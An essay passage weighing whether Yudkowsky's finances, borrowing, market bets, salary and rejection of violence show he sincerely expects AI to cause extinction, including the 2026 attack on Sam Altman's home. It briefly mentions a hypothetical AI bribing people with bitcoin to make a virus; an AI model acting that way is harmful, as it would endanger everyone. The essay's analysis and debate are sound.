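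So Soares and Yudkowsky have a good answer to the giant loan but not to these smaller ones. People with investments can also borrow against them, as one of Grilo's commenters suggested, but Colbourn pointed out that a crash could force them to sell when prices are low. A better reply for Soares and Yudkowsky is that people with savings can spend those first. They say they could already afford to retire, so they have little reason to pay a bank 6% for money to enjoy themselves with.

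### How much borrowing would make sense?

*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, gives the argument for borrowing. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information. In their example, someone believes humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year and will earn the same as this year if it survives. If the real interest rate is zero, this person can borrow $10 and expect to repay $5 on average. Borrowing the first $10 stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%.

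The person should still limit their borrowing, because they have to live on what is left if doom doesn't come. Chow and colleagues' economic model makes the standard assumption that each doubling of someone's spending is worth the same to that person. On that assumption, the person in their example should borrow a third of a year's income, spending 133% of their income this year and 67% next year if the world survives. At an interest rate of 50%, they should borrow only 11%. With a 90% chance of doom and no interest, they should borrow 82%. Caplan is right that pessimists have a reason to borrow, but they should borrow "massively" only if they are nearly certain of doom and can borrow at low interest.

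Chow and colleagues suggested that people who expect AI soon might also borrow to pay for good works now, including AI safety research. In the discussion that followed, someone asked Yudkowsky whether effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources, should borrow to spend on AI safety. Yudkowsky answered, "Not until timelines are even blatantly shorter than present". He added that long-term loans would have to be available and that there would have to be something useful to do with the money.

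His answer was about funding a cause, so it isn't much of a guide to whether he should borrow for himself. It also dates from January 2023. Soares now thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years, which arguably meets the first condition, and MIRI's fundraising suggests it can find uses for money. The lack of suitable loans is still an obstacle.

### Can a pessimist make money on the markets?

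Instead of borrowing from a bank, a pessimist could bet against investors who expect life to go on. *AGI and the EMH* argues that this should be very profitable if AI is about to transform the world. People who expect to die soon or become very rich have little reason to save. If either belief spreads, fewer people will lend and more will want to borrow, so real interest rates will rise.

Economists summarise this as r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. Chow and colleagues put researcher Ajeya Cotra's AI forecasts into a model of this kind and got a thirty-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022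 was 1.6%.

The model predicts high interest rates whether transformative AI brings doom or utopia. Raising the chance that the AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% moved the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Low rates therefore suggested that investors expected neither outcome soon. Anyone who thought investors were wrong could bet on rates rising by short-selling long-term government bonds, which means selling borrowed bonds in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The price of a typical fund of such bonds would fall by roughly 60% if real rates rose by three percentage points. Paul Christiano, the more hopeful alignment researcher who discussed Yudkowsky's 2022 post, had said publicly that he had made such a bet.

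Yudkowsky replied that the essay had mixed up two ideas about what would follow if an infallible being told you that everyone would be dead in 2030. He agreed with the "Personal Idea", that you shouldn't bother saving for retirement. But he thought the "Market Idea", that you could expect to profit by betting on higher real interest rates, was false.

Traders who see something early normally profit when everybody else sees it later. A trader who correctly predicts a company's earnings makes money when the company announces them and the price moves. If AI kills everyone suddenly, the other investors never recognize their mistake, so the trader never collects. Even the few professionals who notice the danger have little reason to trade on it, since they will be dead if they are right and may lose their jobs if they are wrong. Yudkowsky imagined that even the best-informed of them would not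 make the trade, but would take their holidays early and spend time with their families in the last week.

He concluded that low interest rates only show that traders don't expect most people to believe in doom within the next few years. He also doubted that anyone could predict what interest rates would do in such strange circumstances. He argued that someone who knew about Covid in advance still wouldn't have foreseen the crash, the steep recovery and the inflation that followed.

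The weak point in Yudkowsky's objection is its assumption that nobody else will catch on in time. The essay's follow-up reply to critics argued that every trade against the market depends on other people eventually coming round, so his objection would rule out far too many trades. It named prominent investors who already expected powerful AI, including Masayoshi Son, who had raised $100 billion partly on that expectation. Another commenter thought the most likely path included a period of fast growth and growing danger before any takeover. Interest rates would probably rise during that period, while traders could still spend their profits.

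Yudkowsky could still be right that the trade is a bad one. A commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that no one in that market discussed AI causing a huge rise in growth, but also that traders there rarely looked more than a year or two ahead. He expected central banks to push back against any early rise in rates. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (2023) objects more simply that a bet on rates ties up money until the money is worthless, because everyone is either dead or rich. A shrewd investor who expected either outcome would therefore just spend more now.

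MIRI wants governments to become alarmed enough to halt AI development. If they did, investors would presumably notice, and a pessimist could profit and live to spend the money. A halt might well lower real interest rates, because it would remove the prospect of explosive growth and some of the risk of extinction. Betting against the shares of AI companies would therefore make more sense than betting on higher rates.

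The economist Tyler Cowen has urged pessimists to bet against shares more generally. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that he had never met an effective altruist who understood finance as well as they understood other subjects. He listed ten quick excuses he had heard for not betting against the stock market, including that shorting is too hard, that Nvidia shares are a better investment, and that nobody can collect if the world ends suddenly. He found it odd that people who thought AI would soon be powerful enough to kill everyone never suggested asking it how to make the trade.

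Cowen suggested continually buying puts with a small share of one's wealth. A put is an option to sell something at a fixed price before a set date, so it gains value when the market price falls, and the buyer can lose only what they paid for it. He stressed that for this to work, prices need to fall only at some point when people recognise that doom might be coming, rather than when it arrives.

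This avoids the most obvious mistake, which is expecting to collect after the end of the world. Cowen calls it hedging, but it doesn't protect anyone against extinction the way fire insurance protects a homeowner. It pays if investors get scared early enough for the winner to use the money. Someone who expects AI to make companies enormously valuable until shortly before it kills everyone could spend years buying puts that expire worthless. If the end came suddenly, as Yudkowsky describes, the last puts would never pay out either.

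## Does his conduct show whether he believes it?

Arguments about Yudkowsky's bets and savings tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether he believes what he says, whether he acts consistently with it, and whether it is true. A smoker can sincerely believe that cigarettes will kill him and keep smoking, and a lobbyist can spend a career acting as if he holds a belief that he doesn't. Sincere people are also often wrong, as Yudkowsky now thinks he was when he tried to speed up AI.

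We can learn something about Yudkowsky's sincerity and consistency from his conduct, but almost nothing about whether AI will kill everyone. A reviewer of his book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Yudkowsky's pessimism had stayed stable since 2022 while AI changed a great deal. The reviewer also judged the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on open questions.

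### How much can one act show?

An act is evidence of a belief only to the extent that believers are more likely to do it than non-believers. Yudkowsky, for example, doesn't pay into a retirement account, but people who can already afford to retire have less use for one. If 90% of believers and 60% of non-believers in his financial position would skip it (these numbers are invented), an observer who started out 50% confident that he is sincere should become only 60% confident, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

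If he had paid into an ordinary pension, the same numbers would put the probability that he believes doom is likely at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. So having a pension would have been stronger evidence that he doesn't believe it than not having one is that he does.

Small pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent acts, each as informative as the skipped pension, would raise an observer's confidence that he believes doom is likely from 50% to 88%. In practice, one fact, such as being comfortably off, may explain several of the acts.

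Most of Yudkowsky's public conduct helps to show that he takes the danger seriously, but it is little help in working out how likely he thinks doom is. A New York Times reporter, in a profile that Currier (2025) reposted, recalled that when they first met, Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. Someone who put the chance at 30% might also devote a career to the problem and neglect a pension. The 99.5% estimate also doesn't include a date by which AI would do this, and how a believer should spend money depends heavily on that date.

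### Does he live too normally?

The psychologist Paul Bloom tells of an unnamed computer science professor who said on a festival panel that there was a 99% chance AI would make humanity extinct in ten years or so. The professor was very funny about how it might bribe people with bitcoin to make a virus. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and he avoided answering. Bloom guessed that this was partly because the professor's views didn't affect how he lived and he didn't want to admit it.

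That is a fair suspicion about the professor, though people also avoid questions about money because it is private. The professor's behavior isn't evidence about Yudkowsky, who has publicly answered the retirement question. A reader of *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* raised a similar doubt about the people Ozy had interviewed, not about Yudkowsky. The reader didn't find their life changes very surprising and would expect to do something wilder if the world were ending.

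The usual defence is that people should plan for the worlds in which they survive. As one commenter put it, if there is a 95% chance that the universe disappears overnight, you plan for the other 5%, and in that 5% you want the retirement savings. Someone who works on detecting new pathogens described living this way. He expects AI to bring serious changes within two to five years and allows for that at work, but he still saves for retirement and books dance performances a year ahead. He reasons that his savings won't matter much if everyone ends up rich or dead, so he makes his personal choices for the case in which AI has a smaller effect.

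This is a good reason to keep some savings, but it doesn't justify saving as much as everyone else. Someone who expects doom with 95% probability is certain to benefit from money they spend today, but has only a 5% chance of benefiting from money they save. The argument is much stronger for things a person gains nothing by giving up early, such as a reputation for honesty or the ability to work with others.

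Another defence compares believers in doom with people who learn that they are dying. On this account, such patients change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, apart from moderate changes in how much they donate, invest and draw from savings. If so, ordinary spending would be weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in doom, because most patients presumably believe their doctors.

The comparison with dying patients isn't very close, though. A dying patient may be too ill to enjoy spending and usually has people to leave money to, whereas extinction would kill the heirs too. One proposed explanation for the patients' steady spending is that people resist fully accepting that they will die. If so, the comparison supports the sceptics, because it suggests that people can sincerely state a belief they haven't quite absorbed.

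Yudkowsky's own calm is also hard to interpret, because he adopted it as a policy and recommends it to others. A believer who followed his advice would look much like someone with nothing to worry about. Anyone trying to persuade officials has a practical reason to seem conventional too. If a campaigner told a sceptical official that he had spent his pension on a farewell tour and a bunker full of food, the official would have better evidence of his sincerity but would probably stop listening to him.

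### Borrowing, resting and being paid

Caplan infers belief from conduct most directly when he says that sincere pessimists would borrow heavily, though he was writing about believers in general. A reader of his post was puzzled that believers weren't betting Caplan much more, since betting seemed an easy way to have more fun before the end.

By the test above, Caplan would need to show that many sincere believers in Yudkowsky's circumstances would take on such debt, and the lack of suitable loans makes that doubtful. Yudkowsky's not having borrowed is therefore weak evidence about what he believes. It would be stronger evidence about a believer who had no savings and a valuable house, expected the end within five years, and badly wanted to travel.

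Some people have criticised Yudkowsky for not working hard enough. In an online argument about MIRI, someone described him as having no workable alignment plan and deciding to live off donations, "running out the clock". A commenter objected that this amounted to accusing him of a scam. Another saw nothing blameworthy in this, arguing that nobody else had a workable plan, that Yudkowsky had recently been on a sabbatical, and that everyone who expects to die is in some sense running out the clock.

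Yudkowsky thinks extra effort achieves little when survival is very unlikely. If he believes doom is nearly certain, we would expect him to rest, so his taking time off isn't evidence that he doesn't believe it.

One critic argued that MIRI's "business model" depends on alarm, since it pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. The critic reasoned that if the two men announced that the risk was extremely low, the donations would stop and they would have few other jobs to go to.

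The point about other jobs is weak for Soares, who was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI. Defenders of the salaries pointed out that AI companies also pay a great deal. By one estimate, a researcher on OpenAI's team for severe risks starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares.

Yudkowsky replied that he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency from outside MIRI. As he understood it, the donor partly wanted to give him enough savings to speak more freely, because MIRI had paid him very little in earlier years. Another participant said more bluntly that the gift was meant to make him rich enough to say that AI risk was no big deal and shut MIRI down.

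The years of low pay are the stronger part of this reply, because someone who gave the same warning when it earned him little probably didn't invent it for the money. The gift also weakens his financial motive for keeping quiet if he changed his mind, but a large salary can still make a person slow to reconsider. Money isn't the only reward, either. Caplan mentions Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples", and a donor can't compensate him for losing them.

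Another participant wrote that if he were as worried as Yudkowsky, he would give practically everything he earned above Soares's salary to efforts to reduce the risk. Someone replied that passing the money on would be unfair to a donor who wanted Yudkowsky to have it. That answer applies to the gift but not to his salary. Yudkowsky could think that more money would do little good, which would fit his low opinion of most existing projects, though MIRI was itself asking the public for money. The criticism has some force as a complaint about priorities but less as evidence of insincerity, because plenty of people sincerely believe in causes to which they don't give most of their income.

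### What speaks in his favour?

The best evidence that he is sincere is that he has worked on the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, and for much of that time the subject was obscure and badly paid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of people with his abilities who believed in the danger would do this, and 2% of those who didn't. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that he believes it or doesn't would then be about 94% confident that he does. The 2% includes people who began as believers and stayed out of habit or because they liked their colleagues. Whatever the right figures are, they must be further apart than the ones for pensions.

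MIRI has also said things that a cynical fundraiser would avoid. MIRI (2025) told prospective donors that it had turned from research to raising an alarm, and Soares had already admitted that the research had largely failed. A charity that wanted donations above all would do better to say that its work was steadily reducing a serious danger, and it would be unlikely to choose a spokesman who tells reporters that they have a 0.5% chance.

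Voicing unpopular opinions can also signal sincerity, because the speaker loses something by it. Yudkowsky's extreme forecasts have made it easy for economists and many AI researchers to dismiss him. But the forecasts have also made him famous, and other groups may admire him for the same positions. The loss is clearest when his own allies wish he would stop, as some did after the 2022 post.

### Would a sincere believer turn to violence?

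In April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) described him as an "AI doomer". Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that two groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack and denied that he had ever been a member.

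Critics had long argued that people who really believed Yudkowsky would do more than write, and the attack revived that argument. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* based its version on utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their consequences, so that a larger harm can justify a more extreme response. If the harm is extinction and petitions fail, there seems to be "no logical ceiling" on what a consistent believer may do. The article accepted that the leading figures' condemnations seemed sincere, but complained that none of them had explained what should happen if democracy proved too slow.

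In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "relatively safe" to be around while the world was ending, because he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would save the world, and no such act would. He also distrusted the kind of calculation that seems to recommend such acts. In his example, some people who consider robbing a bank to give the money to the poor see that the poor would be helped but miss the damage to trust, the chance of being caught and the harm to the cause. He advised people who reason like this to stop calculating consequences and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

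Several readers objected. One argued that a cornered rat should always fight, and that breaking moral rules would be worth it for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in the odds. Doing so might gain a few years, the reader suggested, and something unexpected might turn up in that time. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then almost certainly have everybody die anyway. Another commenter pointed out that people are usually wrong about such tiny improvements and often mistake harm for help.

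A shrewder objection was that people who dislike breaking moral rules can keep looking for hidden side effects until they find enough bad ones to justify keeping the rules, then stop. That is a real risk for anyone who argues as Yudkowsky does, but stopping the search too soon seems worse, because it may lead a person to hurt someone for nothing.

Three days after the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky published a fuller answer, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, since a datacentre abroad can kill people as easily as one nearby. He also argued that stopping any one person or company would not stop the work. An executive who tried to shut down his own laboratory would be replaced, and if a researcher dropped out, another would make the next advance a few months later. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would make everyone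 die slightly later rather than save 5% of humanity.

Violence also drives away the public and the politicians whose support a treaty would need, so being surer of doom doesn't justify it. Yudkowsky compared this to asking how sure a parent must be that their child has cancer before killing puppies is justified, when killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

In effect, the critics multiply enormous stakes by the chance that an act will help. But if the act lowers humanity's chances, larger stakes only make it worse. A few months' delay might have some value to people hoping for a treaty, but an attack that caused the delay would make the treaty less likely.

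One commenter on the essay thought the puppies were a poor comparison, because an attacker believes his target is helping to cause the disaster. That is a fair criticism, though Yudkowsky's point about replacing people still answers the attacker's reasoning. Others disputed his claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often, arguing that victorious movements later hide or excuse their violence and that researchers have little wish to publish the opposite finding. One commenter who had reviewed studies of protest was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work and 90% confident that peaceful protest does, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Yudkowsky therefore has a stronger case that attacks are futile than that they damage the cause.

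His answer depends on a judgement about whether violence works, and in 2022 he told readers not to take it as a promise to "play nice". A critic could therefore ask what would happen if he came to think that an attack would succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz addresses this in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* by saying that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. Yudkowsky led with futility because he expected some people to find moral appeals unconvincing, while the argument that violence would fail applies to everyone. That may be the better way to reach a desperate reader, but it reassures the critic less.

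Some readers may not follow the reasoning, which is a reason to worry about the effects of what Yudkowsky says but not evidence about whether he means it. In *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists*, Dee described the suspect's own writing as "Yudkowsky with every caveat deleted" and warned that an unstable young person could treat the book's message as "a premise he can act on". Yudkowsky had conceded in 2022 that some of his self-described fans did not seem safe, and said he had failed to teach them whatever it was he knew.

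His restraint is also very weak evidence of whether he believes it. If 99.9% of believers and 99.99% of non-believers would never attack anyone over AI, learning that a particular person hasn't done so would lower a 50% chance that they believe it to 49.98%. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the people who feared nuclear war after 1945. They built an international system to limit the spread of the weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove how worried they were.

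His requests to governments are more revealing. In his 2023 article for TIME he wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, and in 2026 he applied this even to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He thought North Korea would probably not retaliate with them, but that the risk should not stop governments from enforcing a treaty that protects everyone. Opponents have quoted the airstrike remark against him ever since, often inaccurately. Someone who privately thought the danger was small could have asked for safety tests and a new regulator, and would have faced much less opposition.
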